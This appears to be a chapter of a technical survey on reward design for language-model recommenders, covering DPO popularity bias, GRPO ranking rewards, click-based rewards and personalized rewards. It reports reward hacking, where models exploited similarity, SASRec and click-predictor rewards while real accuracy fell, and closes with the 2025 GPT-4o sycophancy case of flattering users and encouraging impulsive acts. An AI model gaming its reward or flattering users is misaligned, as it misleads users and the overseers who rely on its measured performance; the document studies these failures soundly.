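### Concentration on popular items

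A model can score well by recommending the same popular items to everyone. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, argue that DPO encourages this. They derive the policy that DPO would reach if training fully succeeded:

$$\pi^*(e|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(e|x)\left(\frac{p(e|x)}{q(e|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p$ is how often users with context $x$ choose an item, and $q$ is how often training uses it as a negative. With random negatives, $q$ is the same for every item, so only $p$ matters. If users choose one film twice as often as another, DPO multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 2 when $\beta$ is 1.

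Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 items in five popularity groups, with no user history in the prompt. After SFT, the model slightly favored the most popular group, and after DPO nearly all its recommendations came from that group. This is the worst case, because without a history $p$ is overall popularity. When the prompt includes what a user has liked, the same formula favors the items most probable for that user, which may differ between users.

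Their main experiments, which did include histories, showed no such collapse with S-DPO. The three most frequent items received 21% of recommendations on the CD dataset, down from 26% with SFT alone, and 35% on Steam, down from 39%. Their share barely changed on the other two datasets. Ding and colleagues also found less popularity bias with S-DPO than with SFT when the model chose from a list of candidates. Severe concentration therefore seems to depend on the setting, but even 21% is a large share for three items in a catalog of 13,000.

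SPRec counters concentration by using the model's own recommendations as negatives. In each of five rounds, SPRec has the model recommend an item for each training example, trains it with SFT on the chosen items, and then applies DPO with the model's recommendation as the rejected output. An item the model recommends too often becomes a negative more often, which raises $q$ and lowers the item's probability. If the model already recommends each item as often as users choose it, $p/q$ is 1 and the formula implies no further change. SPRec thus aims to stop training from amplifying popularity, but it does not try to give every item an equal chance.

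The table compares self-play to random negatives, with training otherwise identical. The hit rate at 5 is the share of cases in which the chosen item ranks in the top five.

| Dataset | Share of top three items, random | Share of top three items, self-play | Hit rate at 5, random | Hit rate at 5, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 22% | 15% | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| Goodreads | 34% | 22% | 0.042 | 0.033 |
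| CDs | 25% | 17% | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Steam | 25% | 26% | 0.086 | 0.091 |

Concentration fell by about a third on three datasets and did not improve on Steam. Accuracy fell by a fifth on Goodreads and slightly on the CD dataset, but rose on the other two. Each dataset has about 1,000 test cases, and the drop on Goodreads amounts to nine of them, so the loss in accuracy is uncertain. The SFT step limits this loss. On MovieLens, omitting it reduced the hit rate from 0.039 to 0.018, although the recommendations became more varied.

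Chen, Gao and colleagues trained a model with a reward only for matching the mix of genres in each user's history, not for accuracy. The mix improved, but the share of relevant items that the model found fell almost to zero. Adding NDCG to the reward prevented this drop, and the resulting models were more accurate than the SFT model and matched users' genre mixes more closely.

### Unseen items treated as rejected

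Most of these methods treat an item as rejected because the user never interacted with it, but the user may never have come across it. Someone who has not watched *Interstellar* might love it, and S-DPO would still train the model to rank it below *Arrival*.

Random sampling keeps such mistakes rare for any single negative, since most of a large catalog does not interest a given user, but the risk grows with the number of negatives. If a user would enjoy 1% of the catalog, the chance that at least one negative is enjoyable is 3% with three negatives and 14% with 15. It is 88% with 209, the most that Ding and colleagues could fit into memory with NAPO. The enjoyable item is also likely to be a hard negative, so it can receive most of the downward weight. Self-play carries a greater risk, because every negative is the model's top prediction of what the user wants.

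NAPO comes closest to addressing this problem, since it shrinks the margin when SASRec scores the negatives as relevant. But every example in a batch gets the same margin, so NAPO cannot reduce it only for the one film that a user would have enjoyed. SASRec is also trained on the same records, so it may give a film a low score because few people have seen it rather than because the user does not want it.

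Mult-DPO solves a narrower problem. It never uses one of the user's chosen items as a negative for another, but it still treats unrated items as negatives. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that distinguishes several levels of rating. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this version raised NDCG@5 on MovieLens from 0.065 to 0.073, but it kept unrated items at the bottom. BLADE does not sample negatives, but its NDCG reward counts only the user's next ten items as relevant, so an unfamiliar item that the user would have liked adds nothing to the reward.

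Bao and colleagues avoided the assumption by using real dislikes, such as films that a user had rated 3 or lower out of 5. Few services have enough ratings to do this for most users. Records of what each user saw and skipped are more plentiful, though users may skip items for reasons other than dislike.

The usual tests cannot measure the harm, because they rest on the same assumption as the training. If a model recommends *Interstellar* but the user watched *Arrival* next, the recommendation counts as an error, even if the user would have preferred *Interstellar*. A method that wrongly suppresses unfamiliar items can therefore score higher than one that recommends them well. Showing the recommendations to users would be a better test, but all the results above come from past records.

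## Ranking metrics as rewards in recommendation

GRPO has the model recommend several items to the same user and scores each one, so the model's own mistakes serve as negatives, whereas S-DPO draws its negatives at random. SPRec also uses the model's mistakes, but it collects them once per round, while GRPO collects new ones for every update.

The simplest score is 1 for the item the user chose next and 0 for any other. This exact-match reward needs no reward model, and the only way to earn it is to recommend the right item. However, it treats all wrong items alike, and for many users it gives the model nothing to learn from.

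### Groups of ones and zeros

Suppose a user watched *Arrival* next, and the model's four samples are *Arrival*, *Interstellar*, *Notting Hill* and *Frozen*. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so GRPO gives *Arrival* an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other films −0.58. Training makes *Arrival* more probable, which should move it up the ranking. But *Interstellar* and *Frozen* get the same penalty, even if the model ranks *Interstellar* above *Arrival* and *Frozen* far below it, in which case only *Interstellar* needs to move.

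If all four samples miss *Arrival*, every reward is 0, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all four samples are correct, because the rewards are again equal. In both cases, only the KL penalty is left in the update, even though the samples take as much compute to generate as any others.

This arithmetic probably explains much of the null result in *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*. Both rewards tested there left the model slightly worse than SFT alone, and only about one in twenty rollout groups (the outputs sampled for one prompt) carried any signal. At that rate, about five prompts in a batch of 100 determine the whole update.

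Even a model of ordinary quality can have such a low rate. If each of four independent samples has a 1.3% chance of being correct, about 5% of groups contain a correct one. With 16 samples, the share rises to 19%. Repeated titles waste some of these samples, and repeats become more common as training concentrates the model's probability on a few items.

### A larger penalty for likelier mistakes

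*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed both the sampling and the reward. Its method, ReRe, trains a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to write the title of the next item. During generation, ReRe blocks every token that does not continue a real title. Beam search extends the most probable partial titles and returns 16 different items.

ReRe keeps the reward of 1 for the right item but gives wrong items a penalty that depends on how probable the model made them. If $\rho_k$ is an item's position among the 16 when the most probable comes first, the reward is

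$$R(e_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_k \text{ is the right item} \\ -\dfrac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{\log(1+\rho_k)}$$

where the sum runs over the wrong items in the group. The penalties always add up to −1, and the likeliest mistake receives the largest share. With four films, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Film, most probable first | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
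|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interstellar* | 0 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.88 |
| *Arrival* (chosen) | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| *Notting Hill* | 0 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| *Frozen* | 0 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.38 |

The penalty now pushes *Interstellar* down more than twice as hard as *Frozen*. This helps ranking because *Interstellar* is the film ranked above *Arrival*. The penalty comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, so it does not show that *Interstellar* suits the user less. If the user would have enjoyed *Interstellar* too, the mistake described for S-DPO becomes worse.

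Tan and colleagues tested the rewards on two sets of Amazon reviews, one for industrial and scientific products and one for toys. They also tried two rewards that give partial credit to wrong items.

| Reward | Industrial, hit rate at 10 | Industrial, NDCG@10 | Toys, hit rate at 10 | Toys, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.171 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 0.073 |
| Exact match with penalty | 0.171 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.076 |
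| Similarity to the right item | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.056 | 0.031 |
| Score from a conventional recommender | 0.089 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.020 |

The penalty raised NDCG@10 by 3% on the industrial set and 4% on the toys set. On the industrial set, the hit rate rose by the equivalent of only one test case out of 4,533, so the NDCG gain came almost entirely from ranking correct items higher within the top ten. A ranking reward should produce this kind of improvement, though the effect is small.

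The sampling mattered much more. With the exact-match reward, replacing ordinary sampling with beam search raised NDCG@10 from 0.104 to 0.122 on the industrial set and from 0.050 to 0.073 on toys. Even without the penalty, ReRe would have beaten the best earlier methods in the comparison, which scored 0.114 and 0.061. Results also improved as the number of recommendations per user grew from 4 to 32. Both findings fit the arithmetic above, since more distinct attempts give the right item more chances to appear. (Beam search is not random sampling, which the theory behind GRPO assumes, but this did not prevent the gains.)

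A model that rarely finds the right item can also benefit from SFT before GRPO. On Yelp, a dataset of local business reviews, ReRe reached an NDCG@10 of 0.021 without SFT and 0.027 with it. Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to the scarcity of such businesses in the model's pre-training data. But on the two Amazon datasets, SFT lowered the final score.

The penalty also produces a signal when no recommendation is right, but that signal contains no information about the user. Suppose *The Martian* replaces *Arrival* in the example, so all four films are wrong. The formula then gives penalties of −0.39, −0.25, −0.20 and −0.17. GRPO magnifies these small differences into advantages of −1.64, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.95. The update makes *Frozen* more probable only because the model had assigned it the lowest probability of the four.

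Such groups are probably common. Even after training, the right item was in the top ten for only 17% of industrial test cases, 11% of toy cases and 5% of Yelp cases. The penalty may still help in these groups by making the wrong answers less likely, so that other titles can appear in later groups. The improvement in the ablation suggests that the penalty does no harm on balance.

### Partial credit that the model exploited

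The two rewards at the bottom of the table were never zero, yet they produced by far the worst models. One used OpenAI embeddings to measure how similar the recommended item's text was to the correct item's text. The other was the recommended item's score from SASRec, the small conventional recommender that NAPO also uses. Both rewards kept rising during training while NDCG fell, which is reward hacking.

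The SASRec reward does not depend on what the user chose, so a model maximizes it by recommending whatever SASRec scores highest. Such a model should at best match SASRec. On the industrial set, the model trained on SASRec's scores reached an NDCG@10 of only 0.041, compared with 0.081 for SASRec itself.

The similarity reward does depend on the item the user chose, but a similar item earns almost as much. If *Interstellar* earns 0.8 for a user who chose *Arrival*, the reward does little to teach the model to distinguish the two. Tan and colleagues used both rewards in place of exact match. Adding a small similarity bonus to an exact-match reward might have a different effect.

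### Scoring the position of the right item

NDCG is another way to give partial credit, since even a wrong recommendation can earn some reward if the right item ranks well. But a model that writes one title has not ranked anything, so the developer needs a way to turn the title into a ranking.

*MGFRec* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that reasons about a user's interests, proposes a title, and receives the ten most similar titles in the catalog along with comments from another language model that plays the user. The model can repeat this up to six times before it gives a final title. A program then ranks the whole catalog by embedding similarity to that title. The reward is the NDCG of this ranking, without a cutoff, or −0.5 if the response breaks the required format.

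*RRCM* (Li, Belligundu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the catalog in a similar way but uses a stepped reward. The model can look up other users' histories and item descriptions before it answers. The reward adds a fixed weight for each cutoff that the right item meets, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100. The table compares the three kinds of reward, assuming a weight of 0.2 for each cutoff.

| Position of the right item | Exact match | Weighted hits | NDCG over the whole catalog |
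|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |

A weighted-hits reward is the same at positions 2 and 5, but it falls with rank roughly as NDCG does, down to the last cutoff. Switching between the two should therefore matter less than switching from exact match to either one.

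NDCG over the whole catalog gives a signal even for bad recommendations, so the model can learn which responses are better long before it gets an answer right. Suppose four responses put the right item at positions 40, 200, 1,000 and 5,000. Exact match would give all four a reward of zero. NDCG gives rewards of 0.19, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.55, 0.15, −0.61 and −1.09.

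This reward also depends on text similarity, but it should be harder to hack than ReRe's similarity reward because it ranks the right item against the rest of the catalog. A generic title can be very similar to the right item but even more similar to 39 others, and it then receives a reward of only 0.19. RLCF uses the same kind of comparison to discourage generic summaries.

The format penalty can obscure this signal. If the fourth response breaks the format and receives a reward of −0.5, its advantage is −1.72, and the other three get 0.74, 0.54 and 0.43. The gap between positions 40 and 1,000 shrinks from 2.17 to 0.31, so the model mostly learns the format from this group. This effect may not last long. Cai and colleagues found that the reward rose quickly while the model learned the format, then more slowly as it learned to recommend.

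On a set of film and television reviews, MGFRec reached an NDCG@10 of 0.025, compared with 0.023 for the best earlier method. In its ablations, the repeated lookups contributed most, since limiting the model to one lookup lowered the score on the validation data from 0.025 to 0.018. No ablation replaced the reward, so the contribution of the NDCG reward is unknown.

### NDCG mixed with rewards for the reasoning

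*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) uses a separate network to turn the language model's text into a ranking. In its method, RPORec, the language model writes its reasoning and describes an item to recommend. The network, which training has already fitted to users' choices, reads both texts and scores items. The accuracy reward is the NDCG of the right item among a sample of negatives. The full reward adds several terms for the text:

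$$r = r_{fmt}\left(\alpha_0 r_{fmt} + \alpha_1 r_{clean} + \alpha_2 r_{ndcg} + \alpha_3 r_{sim} + \alpha_4 r_{comp} + \alpha_5 r_{ent}\right)$$

Here $r_{fmt}$ is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted response gets no reward. The term $r_{clean}$ discourages text outside the required sections. The next two terms compare the reasoning with a summary of it written by a frozen language model. The reasoning earns $r_{sim}$ if the summary preserves its meaning, and $r_{comp}$ is higher the less the summary shortens it. The last term, $r_{ent}$, favors text in which the model was much less certain about a few tokens than about the rest.

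RPORec scored higher than ReRe on all three Amazon datasets in the comparison. On musical instruments, for example, its NDCG@10 was 0.018, against 0.016 for ReRe. In the ablations, removing any of the text terms lowered the score, and removing $r_{sim}$ lowered it the most. No ablation removed NDCG from the reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ranking metric.

A model can also earn higher text rewards without recommending anything better. In a published example, the model recommended the same album with and without the rewards for reasoning. With them, its reasoning was much shorter, and GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, scored the reasoning's usefulness to the recommendation at 0.73 instead of 0.41. The shorter text may be easier to read and take less compute to generate.

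### One reward for a whole list

A model that ranks a list of candidates makes many decisions, and a single NDCG score does not show which were good. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Reasoning to Rank*, where their model ranks 20 candidates for each user. The model writes a separate text about each candidate, so the order of the candidates in the prompt cannot influence the text. A small network, the scoring head, turns each text into a score.

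Sorting the scores gives a ranking, but gradients cannot pass through a sort. Zheng and colleagues therefore use the Plackett–Luce model to sample a ranking in which higher-scoring items tend to come first. The NDCG of this ranking is the reward for both the language model and the scoring head.

The scoring head receives information about individual items, because each score affects the probability of the ranking differently. The language model receives much less, because its training objective multiplies the terms for every token in all 20 texts by the same NDCG. If a sound argument for *Arrival* puts the film first, a careless argument about *Frozen* gets the same reward. These misplaced rewards should average out over many samples, but that requires more data than a separate reward for each text would.

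The method still works well. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached an NDCG@10 of 0.596 when recommending video games, compared with 0.561 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 without task-specific training. Training the language model along with the scoring head improved results greatly, as did supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand. These tests support training on the ranking outcome, but they do not compare NDCG with a simpler reward.

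### Swapping an item with those not yet placed

Pan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *FlexRec*, give each placement in a list its own reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B, orders 30 candidates by writing them one after another. For each item, a program computes how much NDCG the list would lose, on average, if that item changed places with one of the items after it:

$$r_k = \frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K}\left(\text{NDCG}(y) - \text{NDCG}(y^{k\leftrightarrow j})\right)$$

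Here $y$ is the list, $K$ is its length, and $y^{k\leftrightarrow j}$ is the list with the items at positions $k$ and $j$ swapped. If the model ranks three films in the order *Interstellar*, *Arrival*, *Frozen*, and only *Arrival* is relevant, the list's NDCG is 0.63.

| Position | Film | NDCG after each swap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Interstellar* | 1.00 with *Arrival*, 0.63 with *Frozen* | −0.18 |
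| 2 | *Arrival* | 0.50 with *Frozen* | 0.13 |
| 3 | *Frozen* | No later film to swap with | 0 |

The average loss for *Interstellar* is (−0.37 + 0)/2, or −0.18. It is negative because moving the film out of first place would, on average, have improved the list. *Arrival* was the right choice for second place, since the only alternative was *Frozen*. The formula does not define a reward for the last film, but zero is the natural value because no choice remained.

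GRPO then standardizes these rewards across all items in the lists sampled for the prompt. Each item's tokens receive that item's advantage, while the reasoning tokens receive an ordinary advantage based on the whole list.

Items must be swapped only with later ones. If *Arrival* could also swap with *Interstellar*, its reward would fall to −0.12, and training would discourage the best choice available at that point. A simpler reward gives each item only its own contribution to NDCG, here 0, 0.63 and 0, so the harmful choice of *Interstellar* and the harmless placement of *Frozen* get the same reward.

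Pan and colleagues compared these options on KuaiRec, a short-video dataset in which nearly every user has watched nearly every video. They defined relevance as the share of a video's length that the user watched.

| Training, with full feedback | NDCG@5 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.160 |
| GRPO, each item's own contribution | 0.380 | 0.167 |
| GRPO, swaps with all other items | 0.461 | 0.214 |
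| GRPO, one NDCG score for the list | 0.572 | 0.307 |
| SFT | 0.585 | 0.333 |
| GRPO, swaps with later items | 0.607 | 0.336 |

Rewarding each item is therefore not always better than rewarding the whole list. Two of the three item-level rewards did much worse than a single NDCG score for the list, and one of those two barely improved on the untrained model. The third beat the list-level reward by 6% in NDCG@5 and SFT by 4%.

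### Estimating the feedback that is missing

Most services have feedback on only a small share of their items. To simulate this, Pan and colleagues kept 10% of each user's records in KuaiRec and trained a critic to estimate the rest. The critic is a small network that takes a user's history and a video and predicts how much of the video the user would watch. It also predicts a variance, which is larger when the estimate is less reliable.

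A list's weight in training depends on the variances of its items. The weight starts as one divided by the list's variance. The program divides this by the group's average, caps the result at 1, and multiplies the list's advantage by it. With variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 1, 0.86 and 0.43, so the least reliable estimate can still move the model, but less than half as much as the most reliable one.

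With this weighting, FlexRec reached an NDCG@5 of 0.595 in the ablation, close to the 0.607 it reached with full feedback. It scored 0.566 with the same critic but no weighting, and only 0.410 when the gaps were filled with the behavior of similar users. Without the weighting, the model improved quickly at first and then got worse, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors accumulating.

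These results are better than the critic's accuracy would suggest. On KuaiRec, the correlation between its predictions and actual viewing was 0.37, and the correlation between its variance and its squared error was 0.30. On MovieLens, the correlation between variance and squared error was only 0.13, so the critic was often wrong even when its variance was low. Weighting reduces the effect of noise that is reflected in the critic's variance, but it cannot correct a consistent error, for instance if the critic underrates an unfamiliar kind of video with low variance.

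The critic also makes it unclear how much of FlexRec's main result, a 59% gain in NDCG@5 over the untrained model, comes from rewarding items separately. With sparse records, GRPO with one NDCG score per list reached 0.391 and FlexRec reached 0.597. With full feedback, the gap shrank from 0.206 to 0.035. Most of FlexRec's advantage on sparse records therefore seems to come from handling missing feedback, and only a small part from rewarding items separately.

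### Conditions for a finer reward to help

Few of these studies test the reward apart from the rest of the method:

| Study | Reward | Effect of the reward itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Exact match with a penalty for likely mistakes | NDCG@10 3–4% higher than with exact match |
| Pan and colleagues | Swaps with later items | NDCG@5 6% higher than with one NDCG score per list |
| Cai and colleagues | NDCG over the catalog | Not isolated |
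| Zheng and colleagues | NDCG of a sampled ranking | Not isolated |
| RPORec | NDCG and terms for the text | Not isolated for NDCG |
| *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* | Two rewards after SFT | Both slightly worse than SFT |

A finer-grained reward can only help if it differs between outputs for the same prompt, which NDCG does not guarantee. If four responses rank the right item at positions 40, 200, 1,000 and 5,000, NDCG@10 is 0 for all of them, as is exact match. Without the cutoff, the rewards differ if the system ranks the whole catalog. If it ranks only a short list of candidates, the rewards can differ only when the right item is on that list. When it isn't, a better retriever, more samples or more SFT will probably help more than a new reward formula.

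The differences in reward between items also have to come from evidence about the user. ReRe's similarity and SASRec rewards varied from item to item, but they led the model away from the right items. FlexRec's critic also provides only estimates, but it worked because it was fitted to each user's actual viewing and its estimates were given less weight where they were uncertain. If reliable feedback is scarce and no such estimate is available, exact match is the safer reward.

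When a model ranks a long list, training must also credit the reward to the decisions that earned it. This matters less when the model recommends a single item, because that item determines the whole score, or when complete feedback lets a developer write out the best order for each training example. SFT can then imitate that order directly, and on KuaiRec it came within 0.022 of FlexRec in NDCG@5 without sampling any lists during training.

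Even a well-designed ranking reward improves rankings only as measured by the relevance grades used to compute it. Pan and colleagues trained a model to predict viewing on KuaiRec, then asked it to favor trending videos. Its NDCG@10 was higher than the untrained model's (0.611 vs. 0.582), but its recall@5 was lower (0.167 vs. 0.230), so fewer of the most suitable trending videos reached the top five.

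## Rewards from user behavior and for individual users

FlexRec's test data were unusually complete. On most services, people can react only to what the system shows them, so a reward based on their reactions also reflects the system's earlier choices. Developers use such rewards anyway because the evidence comes from users rather than paid assessors.

### What behavior can and cannot show

Every kind of behavior has more than one possible explanation:

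| Behavior | Usual interpretation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The result looked useful | It was at the top, or its title was misleading |
| Long reading time | The page was interesting | The answer was hard to find, or the reader walked away |
| Purchase | The item met a need | It was a gift, or the buyer will return it |
| Another search soon after | The results failed | They raised a new question |

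Purchases are stronger evidence than clicks, but they are rarer and often come days after the recommendation. By then the user has seen many other items, so it is hard to tell which recommendation deserves the reward.

Clicks come quickly and in large numbers, but they suffer from position bias, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Suppose 1,000 people search for a pasta recipe. Result A is in first place and gets 180 clicks, while result B is in fifth place and gets 90. If the reward is the click rate, A earns twice as much as B. But if 90% of people look at the first result and only 30% look at the fifth, the comparison changes:

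| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 5 |
| Click rate | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Probability of being seen | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Click rate divided by that probability | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Of the people who see B, 30% click on it, compared with 20% for A. B gets fewer clicks only because fewer people see it. Developers can estimate how likely people are to see a result in each position by randomly swapping results in a small share of searches. If the same result gets three times as many clicks in first place as in fifth, people are about three times as likely to see it in first place.

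The correction becomes unreliable for results that few people see. If only 2% of users look at a result, each click counts as 50, so a few accidental clicks can determine the reward. If the system never showed an item, its probability of being seen is zero and no correction is possible. This problem is called exposure bias, and the remedies are to show some of these items or to estimate the missing feedback, as FlexRec's critic does. The correction also doesn't help with misleading titles, which attract clicks in any position.

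### Query suggestions trained on clicks

Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompting to Alignment*, used clicks to train a model that suggests queries in the AI assistant of Baidu, a Chinese search company. The model suggests three follow-up questions after an answer, about eight short refinements (such as "more elegant") for a writing request, and one hint in the search box.

Min and colleagues used a simple method to turn clicks into DPO pairs. They treated a list with a clicked query as the preferred output and had the model generate another list without that query as the rejected output. No user saw the rejected list, so there is no evidence that it was worse. Training on these pairs barely helped, which they attribute to noise in the clicks.

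They had more success with a small model that predicts clicks. It reads the user's query, the suggestions higher in the list and the suggestion in question, and it outputs a click probability $p_k$. Where users can click on several suggestions, the reward for a list is the probability of at least one click:

$$r(x,y) = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{N}(1-p_k)$$

If three suggestions have click probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, the list's reward is 0.115. When users can choose only one suggestion, the reward is the sum, 0.12.

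To build the preferred list, the program adds one suggestion at a time and keeps the partial lists with the highest predicted reward. The rejected list is the lowest-scoring of several random samples. After each round of DPO, the new model generates new pairs, and the rounds repeat until the predicted click rate stops rising.

The predicted reward was open to hacking. The predictor gave long suggestions higher scores, and the top-scoring lists often repeated the same idea. The team therefore paired lists of similar length and used a larger language model to filter out near-duplicates.

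To handle position bias, they gave the predictor each suggestion's place in the list, rather than dividing clicks by the probability that the suggestion was seen. For follow-up questions, adding position raised the chance that the predictor scored a clicked suggestion above an unclicked one from 75.2% to 75.7%. The predictor can separate position from quality only if good suggestions sometimes appear lower in the list. This is harder if the language model usually writes its best suggestion first, although the live system's deliberate randomness should help.

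| | Follow-up questions | Writing refinements | Search-box hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate, SFT only | 12.3% | 22.8% | 6.8% |
| Predicted click rate, DPO on raw clicks | 12.3% | 23.0% | 7.3% |
| Predicted click rate, repeated DPO on predicted clicks | 27.1% | 35.7% | 12.1% |
| Predicted gain over SFT | 120% | 56% | 78% |
| Gain in a seven-day live test | 63% | 24% | 42% |

The live gains are large, but about half the size predicted. The same predictor chose the training pairs and scored the results, so DPO favored lists whose click rates the predictor overestimated. The predictor's training data also came from the SFT model, whose suggestions rarely had such high click rates.

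Human assessors found the new suggestions more closely related to the user's query, but less distinct from the query, the assistant's answer and each other. Users may therefore have clicked more but found less new information. A click on a follow-up question can also mean that the first answer left something out. Min and colleagues interpret the rising click gains during the test week as a sign of a better user experience, but they did not measure satisfaction.

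### Why satisfaction has no clear test

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system at YouTube in which Gemini models propose changes to the video recommender, including its reward. Recommender systems, they write, "lack a clear oracle for user satisfaction". A program can check immediately whether a simulated robot succeeded, but nobody observes user satisfaction directly, and the evidence for it, such as survey answers and return visits, is sparse, noisy and often weeks late.

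Comparing training losses doesn't show which reward is best. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. One agent therefore compares candidate rewards by a proxy, such as how well the recommender's scores match long watches. Another agent selects candidates for live experiments and records the results, so that later proposals can avoid changes that looked good offline but failed in live experiments.

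One new reward included a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with the site. In the live experiment, this reward raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the part of YouTube under test by 0.17%. A change to the recommender's architecture raised the narrower metric by 0.12% but had no clear effect on the YouTube-wide one, possibly because people only shifted their viewing from one part of the site to another.

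A live experiment can show that a proxy improves a metric, but someone still has to choose the metric. Wang, Wu and colleagues report gains in "business metrics" that they do not name, so the gains are not evidence that viewers were more satisfied.

### Rewards that depend on the user

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would score the same answer differently for different people. Suppose 60% of people who ask a medical question want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns that short answers win 60% of comparisons, so it gives them a reward 0.41 higher than detailed ones. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the best policy under the KL-penalized goal multiplies the odds of a short answer by more than 3,000. Nearly everyone then gets a short answer, including the 40% who wanted detail.

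Rewards based on shared relevance labels or pooled human preferences don't account for differences between users. Rewards for recommendation partly do, because they treat the item a particular user chose next as the right one. To make the reward depend on the user, *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $r(x,y,u)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $u$ is the user. A developer can train separate parameters for each user, or one model that takes information about the user as input.

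The main obstacle is that most users give too little feedback to learn from, so many methods share information between people with similar preferences. Xie and colleagues cite a method by Poddar and colleagues (2024) that infers hidden factors for each user and gives them to the reward model. Training uses the same pairwise loss as RLHF, with $r(x,y,u)$ in place of $r(x,y)$.

As a simple example, suppose users differ only in whether they like detail, and one choice in ten goes against a user's usual preference. A new user has a 40% chance of preferring detail. This rises to 86% if the user picks the detailed answer in one comparison, and to 98% if they pick it in two. Two comparisons are enough because the reward model has already learned from other people's choices what each group likes.

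This shortcut works badly for someone who resembles no group in the training data. A fixed profile also would not capture preferences that change with the situation. For example, a doctor may want detailed answers at work and quick ones at home.

### Instructions as part of the reward

Users can also state what they want. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Controllable Recommendations*, Lu, Lian and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to follow requests for more or fewer items from a category, or for a certain proportion of them. They first used SFT on lists that combined the user's actual next item with SASRec recommendations filtered to fit the request, then trained the model with PPO on rule-based rewards.

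Half of each item's reward depends on the user's tastes, and the other half depends on whether the item fits the instruction. In the taste half, the item the user chose next scores 1, and an item scores −1 if it does not exist, repeats an earlier one, is already in the user's history or exceeds the requested number. Other items get a score based on their rank in SASRec's list.

A further reward covers the whole list and again gives half the weight to the instruction. If a user asks for $k$ items with a share of about $m$ from one category, and the list contains $n$ such items, the instruction score is

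$$\frac{1}{\log_2(|n-km|+2)}$$

When about 30% of a ten-film list should be comedies, a list with three comedies scores 1.00, one with four scores 0.63, and one with five scores 0.50. The table shows how PPO changed the results on the film dataset.

| Request | Measure | SFT only | SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of a category | Share of the list in that category | 81% | 94% |
| Less of a category | Share of the list in that category | 19% | 11% |
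| About 30% from a category | Lists within one item of the target | 59% | 70% |
| At most 20% from a category | Lists that comply | 29% | 46% |

When users asked for more of a category, following the instruction lowered the share of lists that contained the user's next film from 26% to 23%. Both figures are inflated because the requested category was always that of the next film, so the instruction gave away part of the answer. Without the instruction, the SFT model included the film in only 12% of its lists.

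The trained model also performed poorly on combinations absent from its training. When a request named one category to include and another to avoid, only 50% of the recommended films met both conditions, up from 35% after SFT alone. FlexRec, a later method with a similar aim, had mixed results when asked to favor trending videos.

An instruction can also correct a misleading record of behavior. Someone who keeps watching gambling videos but wants to stop can ask for fewer of them, while a reward based on watch time would favor showing more.

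### User ratings and the 2025 sycophancy case

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers.

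Offline evaluations looked good before the launch, and people in a small live test liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, without a launch test for sycophancy. The company's live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they could easily miss a fault in a reward based on the same ratings. A live experiment is a better check when it measures something the reward leaves out. OpenAI did not publish a test of the update without the ratings reward, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

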